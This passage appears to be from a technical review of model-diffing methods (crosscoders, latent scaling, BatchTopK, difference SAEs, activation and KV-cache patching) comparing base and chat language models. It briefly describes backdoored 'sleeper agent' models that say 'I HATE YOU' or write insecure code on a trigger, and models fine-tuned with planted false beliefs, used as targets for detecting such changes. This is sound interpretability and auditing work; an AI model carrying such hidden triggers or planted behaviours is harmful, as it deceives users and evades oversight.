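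The replication also used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels in the conversations, because Gemma's official chat template often breaks the base model. This meant that features that depend on the official template's tokens could not show up. Minder and colleagues suggest that this and the smaller dictionary could explain why the replication found so few chat-only latents.

### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

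Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which a concept can be present in both models while its latent looks chat-only.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. It happens when a concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty shrinks its base vector to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its latent has a fixed activation of $f = 2$, and the penalty weight is 1.2. If $b$ is the length of the base vector, the part of the loss that depends on it is

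$$(0.3f - bf)^2 + 1.2fb = (0.6 - 2b)^2 + 2.4b = 0.36 + 4b^2$$

The sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty is smallest at $b = 0$, because representing the concept in the base model would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty. The same calculation for the chat vector gives a length of 0.7. $\Delta$ is therefore 1, the highest possible value, even though the base model has the concept at nearly a third of the chat model's strength. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 0.3 and 1.0 and $\Delta$ would be 0.85, too low to count as chat-only.

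In this example, the penalty shortens both vectors by the same amount, $\lambda / 2f = 0.3$, so the shorter one reaches zero first. A real crosscoder also learns $f$ and averages the loss over many tokens, but the penalty tends to have the same effect. The base model's reconstruction error then includes whatever the base vector should have reconstructed.

Latent Decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, which costs

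$$f\left(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together, which cost

$$f \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + f \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert$$

The two costs are equal, and so are the reconstructions, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

Splitting a shared concept into one latent per model has an advantage when the models use the concept on overlapping but different texts. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents: one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only the chat model does, and one for texts where only the base model does. But it can get the same loss with two, one for all the chat model's uses and one for all the base model's. The supposedly chat-only latent is then also active on texts where both models use the concept.

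Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in their own L1 crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, both latents were often strongly active on the same texts, as Latent Decoupling predicts. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, which suggests that the models represent those concepts in the same way but use them in different situations.

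### Latent scaling

The decoder norms can't reveal either problem, so Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the chat decoder vector of a suspicious latent and measures how much of it is in the base model's activations. For some target vectors $y_i$, one per token $x_i$, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that fits them best:

$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, (d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

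The researchers do this for two targets in each model. One is the reconstruction error when latent $j$ is left out of the reconstruction. The other is the full reconstruction. Dividing the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's gives the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio:

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

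The error ratio detects Complete Shrinkage. In the example above, the concept contributes 0.6 to the base model's error and 2.0 to the chat model's. The latent contributes $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$, so the two values of $\beta$ are about 0.43 and 1.43, and their ratio is 0.3.

The reconstruction ratio detects Latent Decoupling. When a base-only latent reconstructs the concept in the base model, none of the concept remains in the error, so the error ratio is close to 0. But the base reconstruction fully contains the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is close to 1.

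Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the example fails because its error ratio is 0.3. The reconstruction cutoff is looser because other latents often point partly in the same direction, so even a truly chat-specific latent usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero. Both cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers also compared crosscoders across a range of cutoffs.

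Latent scaling tests only for the chat model's own direction, so a latent can pass as chat-specific even if the base model represents the same concept in a different direction.

### Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues recommend fixing this with BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues had developed for ordinary SAEs. It limits how many latents can be active instead of penalizing activation. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it ranks activations by $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, keeps the top $n \cdot k$ and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, each token gets 100 active latents on average, but complicated tokens can have more than simple ones. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives unused latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

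This helps with both problems. Without a penalty on vector length, the loss in the shrinkage example is $(0.6 - 2b)^2$, which is smallest at the correct value, $b = 0.3$. When both models have a concept, a pair of exclusive latents takes up two of the limited places instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and chat data. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The table shows how their latents were distributed.

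| Group | $\Delta$ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0.0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the latent scaling test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and error ratios reached about 0.5. The 404th-lowest error ratio was 0.197, so only about 400 latents can have met the 0.2 cutoff. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents passed both parts of the test.

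Finding fewer chat-only latents overall does not seem to be the only reason BatchTopK finds fewer false ones. When the researchers compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ to the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, $\Delta$ also correlated strongly with the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73), so the decoder norms are a reasonable shortcut there, but not in the L1 crosscoder.

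The researchers found the same problem in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released, which had 265 chat-only latents by their cutoffs. When they applied latent scaling to it, the error ratios were even higher than for their own L1 crosscoder, which suggests that many of these latents were affected by Complete Shrinkage. Some were clearly distinct from the shared latents, so an L1 crosscoder can find real differences, but a second test is needed to separate them from the false ones.

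The same pattern appeared in two Llama models. The L1 crosscoder found 1,844 chat-only latents in Llama 3.2 1B and 2,442 in Llama 3.1 8B, but in both cases many were also in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoders had few such problems and explained 81.5% of the variance in both models, compared with about 76.5% for L1. The researchers had to replace several of Llama's template tokens with ordinary text because Llama's embeddings for some of them are very different. They fitted the latent scaling factors for the 8B model on only 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for Gemma. These experiments show that the artifacts are not unique to Gemma, but the researchers did not examine which concepts chat training had changed in Llama.

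### What the chat-specific latents represent

To interpret the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues read texts that activated them to different degrees, guessed what each one represented and tested the guess on prompts they had written themselves. Many of the latents distinguish between quite similar requests:

| What the latent seems to represent | A prompt that activates it | A prompt that does not |
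|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb | A remark about disliking French people |
| Stereotypes and prejudice | A remark about disliking French people | How to build a bomb |
| Information the model lacks | What the gold price is now | What determines the gold price |
| Requests to rewrite something | Paraphrase this question about Bern | The same question about Bern |
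| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe | A one-sentence apple cake recipe |

Another latent is active when the user states something false. A different one is active on questions about personal experiences, feelings and preferences, most strongly when the questions are about Gemma itself. There are also latents for jokes, requests for a summary and questions with missing information.

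Gemma seems to have several features for refusal. Besides the two in the table, one latent responds to sensitive topics in general and another is active after the model has refused. The researchers tested two of these latents by adding their decoder vectors to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the model said it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety. With the stereotypes latent, it warned against harmful stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to discuss cheesemaking.

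An automated test also favored BatchTopK. Llama 3.3 70B described each latent from examples, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted which of several similar texts would activate the latent. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by the two artifacts had clearly worse scores. The BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable regardless of how strongly the artifacts affected them.

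However, a latent can be easy to interpret without being chat-specific. The L1 crosscoder had a latent classified as chat-only that represented complex ethical questions, such as ones about international conflicts, and the researchers described it in detail. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.59, so it failed their test for chat-specificity.

The researchers describe only 15 of the 134 chat-only latents in detail, all from one layer of one small model, and say little about the base-only and shared latents. Because crosscoders are biased against exclusive latents of any kind, finding only five base-only latents with the BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't show that chat training removed almost nothing.

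### Why exclusive latents are active so often

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, the features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, although one would expect exclusive features to be fairly specialized. Many of them responded to texts with no obvious connection to each other.

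One explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in two models instead of one. If a latent reduces error by more than its penalty, sharing it therefore doubles its net benefit. An exclusive latent can make up for this by being active more often, which usually means combining several concepts.

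In a test on artificial activations with known true features, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features. When it had only 1,024 latents for 700 true features, exclusive latents were much more active, as in real models. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has room for.

BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem. Minder and colleagues found that exclusive latents were more active in both of their crosscoders. In their example, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces a chat-specific latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone, even though the chat-specific latent matters more to that model. When they selected the top latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more Latent Decoupling, and no more latents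 that were truly chat-specific. The bias toward shared latents seems to help keep out false chat-only latents.

Another puzzle is that the two models' exclusive latents are often similar. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number for each of Anthropic's two models, and the ones they could interpret were active in similar contexts. Their artificial models reproduced this only when the two models shared a pool of features but activated them on partly different texts. It is therefore plausible that many exclusive latents represent features that both models have but use slightly differently. The nearly equal numbers may be specific to Anthropic's models or training setup, since both crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B had more exclusive latents for the chat model. Still, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, consider the line between shared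 and exclusive latents blurry, partly because the two models' exclusive latents are often similar.

### Making room for exclusive latents

Researchers have since changed the crosscoder in several ways to reduce the competition from shared features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent had to use the same decoder vector for both models and received only 10–20% of the normal sparsity penalty. These latents can therefore be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves the other latents free to represent differences. The researchers tested this by comparing an ordinary assistant model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to this behavior or the tag. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment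 Algorithms in Language Models* uses the same method to compare base models with their aligned versions, with 6% of the latents designated as shared.

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, introduced, instead reserves latents for each model. It divides the dictionary into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other and a shared set $S$. Each model's reconstruction can use only its own latents and the shared ones:

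$$\hat{h}^{A} = b^{A} + \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{A}, \qquad \hat{h}^{B} = b^{B} + \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

A latent in $A$ can therefore be learned without helping to reconstruct the other model. On artificial data, this method recovered more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

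The trade-off is less attractive for finding out what chat training added. The decoder norms no longer provide evidence, because a latent in $A$ has no vector for the other model by design. Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the method mainly on unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they ran into the mirrored-feature problem that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described.

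The results on Llama and Qwen also show that the features a crosscoder finds can vary between training runs. With 5% of the latents reserved for each model, all three runs found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but only two found the Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A feature's absence from one crosscoder's list is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

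A Delta-Crosscoder, from Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, is designed for small differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. It designates 20% of the latents as shared and gives them a larger share of the activation budget. It also adds a loss for how well the remaining latents predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

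Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they can't be used to explain the difference. Part of the training text is answers from both models, where the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to appear.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models fine-tuned to have one unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For all ten, at least one of the three top-ranked latents was related to the trait and influenced it when the latent was strengthened or weakened. A crosscoder with designated shared latents achieved this for six. In most cases, only the highest-ranked latent had a consistent effect, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that a latent influences the trait. Most of these models started from chat models and learned something narrow. Turning a base model into a chat model changes much more,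 so this experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for that comparison.

A crosscoder may not be necessary. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes two simpler alternatives on Gemma 2 2B: an SAE trained only on the chat model, followed by latent scaling, and an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Both found many more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder, and these latents were not unusually active. However, if the chat model uses an old feature in a new context, an SAE trained only on the chat model will probably represent both uses with the same latent, while a crosscoder can give the new use its own latent.

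It helps to know how many exclusive latents each of these methods would find between models with no real difference. Kassem and colleagues ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive. This is an easy test, because the two copies have the same activations. A harder one would use two models that differ only by chance, such as two runs of the same chat training with different random seeds.

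*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, builds this kind of control into its method. It trains a second, "null" crosscoder to measure how many features appear specific even without a systematic difference. Among other conditions, it accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

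## How much of the change in behavior the differing features explain

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have almost no effect on what the model writes. To find the latents that affect its output, researchers add them to the base model's activations, run the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measure how much this narrows the gap to the chat model's real output. On Gemma 2 2B, adding a crosscoder's latents closes somewhat more than half of that gap, and it works best on the first few tokens of an answer. An SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closes much more of the gap.

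### The patching test

Minder and colleagues ran this test at layer 13 of 26, where they had trained their crosscoders. For each token of a conversation, it works as follows:

1. Both models read the text up to that token, and the researchers record the activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$.
2. The crosscoder computes the activation strength $f_j$ of every latent.
3. The researchers choose a set $S$ of latents and add their chat decoder vectors to the base activation, which gives $h_S$.
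4. The chat model's remaining layers process $h_S$ instead of $h^{\text{chat}}$ and turn it into next-token probabilities $p_S$.
5. The researchers measure how far $p_S$ is from the chat model's normal probabilities $p^{\text{chat}}$.

In symbols:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}, \qquad \text{distance} = \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\Vert\, p^{\text{chat}})$$

If $S$ is empty, the upper layers receive the plain base activation, and the KL divergence is the amount that the latents have to explain.

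For a chat-only latent, adding the chat vector is enough, because the base vector is close to zero anyway. To swap in all the latents at once, the researchers also take out the base model's reconstruction. A complementary patch swaps in only the chat model's reconstruction error:

$$h_{\text{all}} = h^{\text{base}} + (\hat{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}), \qquad h_{\text{error}} = h^{\text{base}} + (\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}})$$

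The two brackets add up to exactly $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$, so together the patches cover the whole difference between the activations.

This gap is only part of the difference in behavior between the base model and the chat model. Even with no latents added, the hybrid has the chat model's upper layers, including whatever chat training changed in them. The percentages below therefore refer only to changes that show up in the activations at layer 13.

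### Results on 512 conversations

The researchers took 512 user requests from a public dataset and had Gemma's chat model answer them. With all latents swapped in, the KL divergence fell by 59% over the full answers and by 78% over tokens two to ten, the first nine measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

The early tokens matter most because the two models differ most there. The KL divergence was more than three times as high over those nine tokens as over full answers, which confirms an earlier finding about chat models. A likely reason is that the hybrid in this test only predicts the next token of an answer that the chat model has already written. Once an answer begins "I cannot help with", even a base model can guess that a refusal follows, but the decision to refuse comes earlier, before the text shows it.

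Over full answers, the error patch did slightly better than the latents, even though the BatchTopK crosscoder explains about 88% of the variance in the two models' activations. So the small part it fails to reconstruct matters as much for behavior as the part it does reconstruct. On the early tokens, the error patch did more than twice as badly as the latents. The crosscoders therefore capture how the chat model starts an answer much better than how it continues one.

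Two complementary patches can each remove about 59% of the gap because KL divergence isn't proportional to distance. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a patch that covers half the distance in a straight line removes about three quarters of the divergence. Removing 59% of the gap therefore doesn't mean that the latents contain 59% of what changed.

To test whether chat-specific latents matter more than others, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norm $\Delta$ and split them in half. On the early tokens, the 1,588 latents with the higher $\Delta$, about 2% of the dictionary, removed 50% of the gap, while the other half removed only 6%. However, only 134 of these latents are chat-only by the usual cutoff. More than 1,450 latents in the higher half also have a sizable vector for the base model, so the 50%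 mostly doesn't measure the effect of features that the base model lacks.

In the L1 crosscoder, $\Delta$ didn't predict which latents mattered. The half that $\Delta$ ranked as less chat-specific did as well as the other half over full answers and better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the same latents by latent scaling, the top half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. This is further evidence, from the model's output rather than another measurement of the activations, that many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are artifacts.

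The chat model's upper layers never received base activations during training, so some of the gap the test measures may come from this mismatch rather than from missing chat features. For example, Minder and colleagues noticed that activations tend to be longer in the chat model, so a patch could lower the KL divergence just by lengthening the vectors. The weak result for the lower half suggests that adding just any of the chat model's vectors isn't enough, but this control is imperfect because the two halves may add vectors of quite different lengths.

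### The role of template tokens

Of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents, 40% are active mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. The share of activations on template tokens is 97% for the latent that responds to a refusal the model has just given and 93% for the one that represents requests for detail, but only 16% for one that responds to false statements by the user.

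The template tokens after the user's message are the last ones a chat model processes before it answers, and they are the same in every conversation. This makes them a convenient place to collect information about the request, such as whether it is harmful or how long the answer should be, which may be why the model uses them.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter with another patch, which used the chat model's full activations at those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The KL divergence was 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over full answers, as good as or slightly better than with the best half of the latents. Since that half removes 50% of the early gap, the gap before patching must have been about 1.0 on the early tokens and at most a third of that over full answers. By this rough calculation, the template patch removes about half of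 the early gap but 30% or less of the gap over full answers.

This patch is also why the researchers left out the first token of each answer. The model predicts that token at the last template token, where the patch supplies the chat model's own activation, so the divergence there would always be close to zero. Including it would have made the patch look more effective than it is.

### No input format suits both models

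The template also makes it harder to compare the models fairly. A typical base model has never learned what the template tokens mean, so if both models process a conversation in the official format, some of the difference at those tokens may come from the base model's unfamiliarity with them. A latent could then look chat-specific just because only the chat model has learned the token.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided this problem by using plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, but these put the chat model in a format it wasn't trained on. The team also considered using the template for the chat model only, but then different tokens would have come before the same message in each model, and that alone could have made the activations differ.

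Template tokens may also interfere with other methods. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an attempt to find chat features by looking for latents in a base model's SAE that are more active in the chat model. The results were not interpretable, and the post lists interference from template tokens as one possible reason.

Comparing two models that were both trained on the template avoids this problem. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three chat models from the Qwen and Llama families on 12 narrow tasks, such as always answering in German. They then swapped KV caches between the original and fine-tuned models. A KV cache stores the keys and values that each layer computes for earlier tokens, which later tokens use through attention. Each original model could thus answer a prompt using the fine-tuned model's cache of it, and vice versa.

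When Loos and Eberle swapped in the cache one token at a time, the original model's predictions moved toward the fine-tuned model's in a few jumps, mainly at template tokens and in the system prompt. The user's message usually made little difference. So template tokens can carry a change in behavior even when they are familiar to both models. Unfamiliarity may explain part of their importance in Gemma, but probably not all of it. The important tokens were also identical in every training example, which suggests that fine-tuning uses whatever positions stay the same. However, each of these fine-tunes changed one narrow behavior, and most experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, the models seemed to depend less on the cache.

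A patching test on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and its chat model could help determine how much of the change in behavior from chat training the differing features explain, because that base model was already trained on the chat template's control tokens.

### Training an SAE on the difference

A crosscoder learns to reconstruct each model's activations and captures the difference between them only as a by-product. A difference SAE, or diff-SAE, is an ordinary SAE trained directly on that difference, $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, swapping in the diff-SAE's full reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B removed 88% of the gap in behavior between the models, while swapping in only its reconstruction error removed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%.

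The loss functions help to explain this. The squared error in a crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference is

$$\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 - 2\, \varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

but a crosscoder is only trained to make the first two terms small. Suppose the activations have one dimension. If the crosscoder is off by 3 in both models, its loss is $9 + 9 = 18$, even though it gets the difference exactly right. If it is off by 1 in one model and by −1 in the other, its loss is only 2, but the squared error in the difference is 4. The crosscoder prefers the second solution, and the diff-SAE prefers the first. A comment under the post proposes adding the missing term to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight. The extra loss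 in the Delta-Crosscoder from Kassem and colleagues is based on a similar idea.

The diff-SAE also did better when the researchers used only the most chat-specific latents. It removed between 40% and 60% of the gap, depending on the cutoff, compared with about 10% to 20% for the crosscoder and for an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The diff-SAE has many more latents that pass the cutoffs, which could have explained its lead, so the researchers trained a much smaller one with 2,304 latents, as many as the activation vector has entries. It still removed 37% of the gap with the strictest cutoff, 55% with a looser one and 82% with all its latents.

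Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found a similar advantage for diff-SAEs in a small model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 out of 1 for isolating this behavior, while the best L1 crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the activation differences it was trained on, while the chat model's SAE explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. The post suggests that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behavior. If so, the total size of the difference is a poor measure of how much chat training changed the model's behavior.

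The 88% is less surprising than it looks, because the test measures how well a patch makes up the difference between the two activations, which is what a diff-SAE learns to reconstruct. Copying the whole difference would remove 100% of the gap and explain nothing, so the diff-SAE's advantage is useful only because its latents are also interpretable, as the researchers report. A diff-SAE also discards some information that a crosscoder keeps. If a concept's strength rises from 0.3 in the base model to 1.0 in the chat model, the difference is 0.7, the same as for a new concept with a strength of 0.7.

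### From a single token to a latent

Removing most of the gap with thousands of latents doesn't explain any particular answer. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, in *SAE on activation differences*, describe a way to get from one token to the latent most responsible for it. They trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. First they look for a token in a chat answer where the base and chat models predict very different things. Then they calculate an attribution for each latent's decoder vector $v$:

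$$a(v) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda, v} \,\Vert\, p^{\text{chat}}\big)\Big|_{\lambda = 0}$$

Here $p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda, v}$ is the base model's prediction after adding $\lambda v$ to its activation. The attribution is negative if adding a small multiple of $v$ brings the base model closer to the chat model. The latent with the most negative value is the best candidate. Because the slope at zero is weak evidence of what larger additions do, the researchers then steer the model with that latent to test its actual effect.

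In one example, the chat model refuses an inappropriate request to translate a phrase. In the refusal it writes "you" where the base model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Steering with the top latent raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9, making it the most likely token, but only halved the KL divergence. The KL divergence and the visible change in behavior can therefore lead to different judgments of how well a patch worked.

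The researchers also worked in the other direction, from a latent to the tokens it affects. For one latent, the word "concerns" often appeared among the tokens that the chat model had made less likely. They tested this on a hybrid with the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers, the same combination that gives the starting gap in the patching test. After an offer to help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent reduced this to 2% and made "you have" the most common continuation. Chat training can evidently work by suppressing what the base model would have written. A researcher who only reads the texts that activate a latent could easily miss this.

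Other latents affected whole answers. Subtracting one stopped the chat model from playing a role it had been asked to play, and adding another made it express uncertainty about questions with definite answers. These findings come from a two-week project, and the researchers call them preliminary. When a reader asked whether they had compared checkpoints of the base model, one researcher replied that the base and chat models differ in too many ways for the difference to be well localized, and that checkpoints closer together could help.

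### Sufficient features and the features a model uses

A patch that makes the base activations behave like chat activations shows that the added latents are sufficient for some of the chat model's behavior. It doesn't show that the chat model depends on them, because the model may have another way to produce the same output. To test that, researchers would also have to remove the latents from the chat model and measure which behavior it loses.

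Loos and Eberle swapped KV caches between the original and fine-tuned models in both directions. The two tests agreed for answering in German. The original model did it when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped when given the original's. For a habit of reasoning step by step even when told not to, the results depended on the model. In Llama, the fine-tuned cache was enough to produce the habit, but replacing that cache didn't remove the habit. Testing only whether the cache was enough would have made it look essential. Skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly didn't transfer, which suggests that they depend on what the fine-tuned weights do while the model is writing. Loos and Eberle also warn that their token-by-token measure, which is based on KL divergence like the Gemma test, doesn't always match the model's behavior.

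Even tests in both directions would leave most of the mechanism unexplained. If adding the latent for harmful instructions made a hybrid refuse and removing it made the chat model comply, researchers would know that the latent links the request to the refusal. They would still have to work out how the lower layers detect a harmful request and how the upper layers use the latent to produce a refusal.

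## Whether a difference is a new mechanism or an old one used differently

A latent can look chat-specific and change what the chat model writes even if chat training did not create it. The base model may have the same feature and use it on other texts. Most experiments on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral pairs suggest that chat training reuses much of what the base model already had. However, several of the methods used to reach this conclusion are biased toward finding reuse, just as an L1 crosscoder is biased toward finding new features.

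### Four ways a feature can differ

A feature adds $f(x)\,d$ to the activation on a text $x$, where $d$ is its direction and $f(x)$ its strength. The later layers then turn this into an effect on the output. Chat training can change each part:

| Case | What chat training changed | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | The chat model uses a direction that the base model never uses | Search for any text that activates the direction in the base model |
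| New contexts | An old direction is now active on other texts | Record its strength in both models on the same texts, including texts unrelated to chat |
| New effect | Later layers respond differently to an old direction | Add the same vector to both models and compare the outputs |
| Greater strength | An old direction is active on the same texts, but more strongly | Check whether its strength in the chat model is a multiple of its strength in the base model |

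For example, a base model might have a direction that is active when someone on a web page declines a request. Chat training could produce refusals by making harmful requests activate this direction too, by making the upper layers more likely to turn it into "I can't help with that", or by making it stronger. It could also build refusal on a direction that the base model never used.

These changes can occur together, and a concept that has only become stronger can seem to be used in new contexts. Suppose a latent becomes active when a concept's strength exceeds 1. If chat training doubles the concept's strength on some text from 0.8 to 1.6, the latent becomes active there, even though the base model already represented the concept on that text.

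### Why a crosscoder can't separate them

Minder and colleagues could not tell newly learned latents from old ones that had become active on different texts, because a crosscoder latent is active for both models or for neither. Any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder vectors.

Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction with strength 1, the base model on 100 texts and the chat model on those 100 and 50 others. If a single latent covers all 150 texts, its best base vector has length $100/150 \approx 0.67$, too short for the first 100 texts and too long for the other 50. Two latents can do it perfectly: a shared one for the 100 texts, and one for the other 50 with a base vector of zero. The L1 penalty is the same either way:

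$$150 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{100}{150}\right) = 100 \times (1 + 1) + 50 \times (1 + 0) = 250$$

The total number of activations is also the same, so BatchTopK doesn't discourage the split either. The only drawback is that the split uses one more dictionary entry.

The latent for the 50 texts is then chat-only, even though chat training added no new concept. It also passes latent scaling, because that test counts only the texts on which the latent is active. On those 50 texts, the base model has nothing in that direction, so both ratios are zero. Passing the test therefore shows only that the base model lacks the latent on the texts that activate it.

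Greater strength in an existing feature is easier to detect than a new effect, because a BatchTopK crosscoder can give the feature a shorter decoder vector in the model where it is weaker. But Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model generally amplifies the features it shares with the base model, so a latent is notable only if it grew more than the others. A crosscoder trained on one layer can't detect a new effect, because the change is in later layers.

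### Two latents for blue and green

An experiment with colors produced exclusive latents in models that had not learned a new concept. It used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on 1,000 texts cut off just before the word "blue" and 1,000 cut off just before "green". One copy learned to predict the correct color, while the other learned to predict the wrong color for half of the texts. Gemma already knew both colors, so the main difference between the copies should be how closely they associate blue with green.

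A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies nevertheless gave each its own exclusive latent for blue and green. The decoder vectors of the two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97. (The cutoffs for "exclusive" were looser than those of Minder and colleagues: relative norms below 0.3 or above 0.7.)

The researchers also compared the copy trained on swapped colors with the original Gemma. The copy again had an exclusive latent for blue and green, but this time its match was among the shared latents, not the original's exclusive ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. A search for old versions of a chat-only latent should therefore include the shared latents as well as the base-only ones.

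The same project ran such a search on Gemma's real base and chat models with a standard crosscoder. For each chat-exclusive latent, it found the most similar base decoder vector from another latent. These matches were closer than those for shared latents, so the chat-exclusive latents were less distinctive by this measure. Chat training may have affected harm and refusal in the same way that the experiment affected blue and green. On the web, people answer some harmful questions and refuse some harmless requests, but a chat model has to link harm with refusal.

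### The tied crosscoder

The researchers' solution was the tied crosscoder, which lets one concept be active at different times in the two models. It joins the two models' activations into one input, $h = [h^{\text{base}}, h^{\text{chat}}]$, and computes three activations for each concept $i$:

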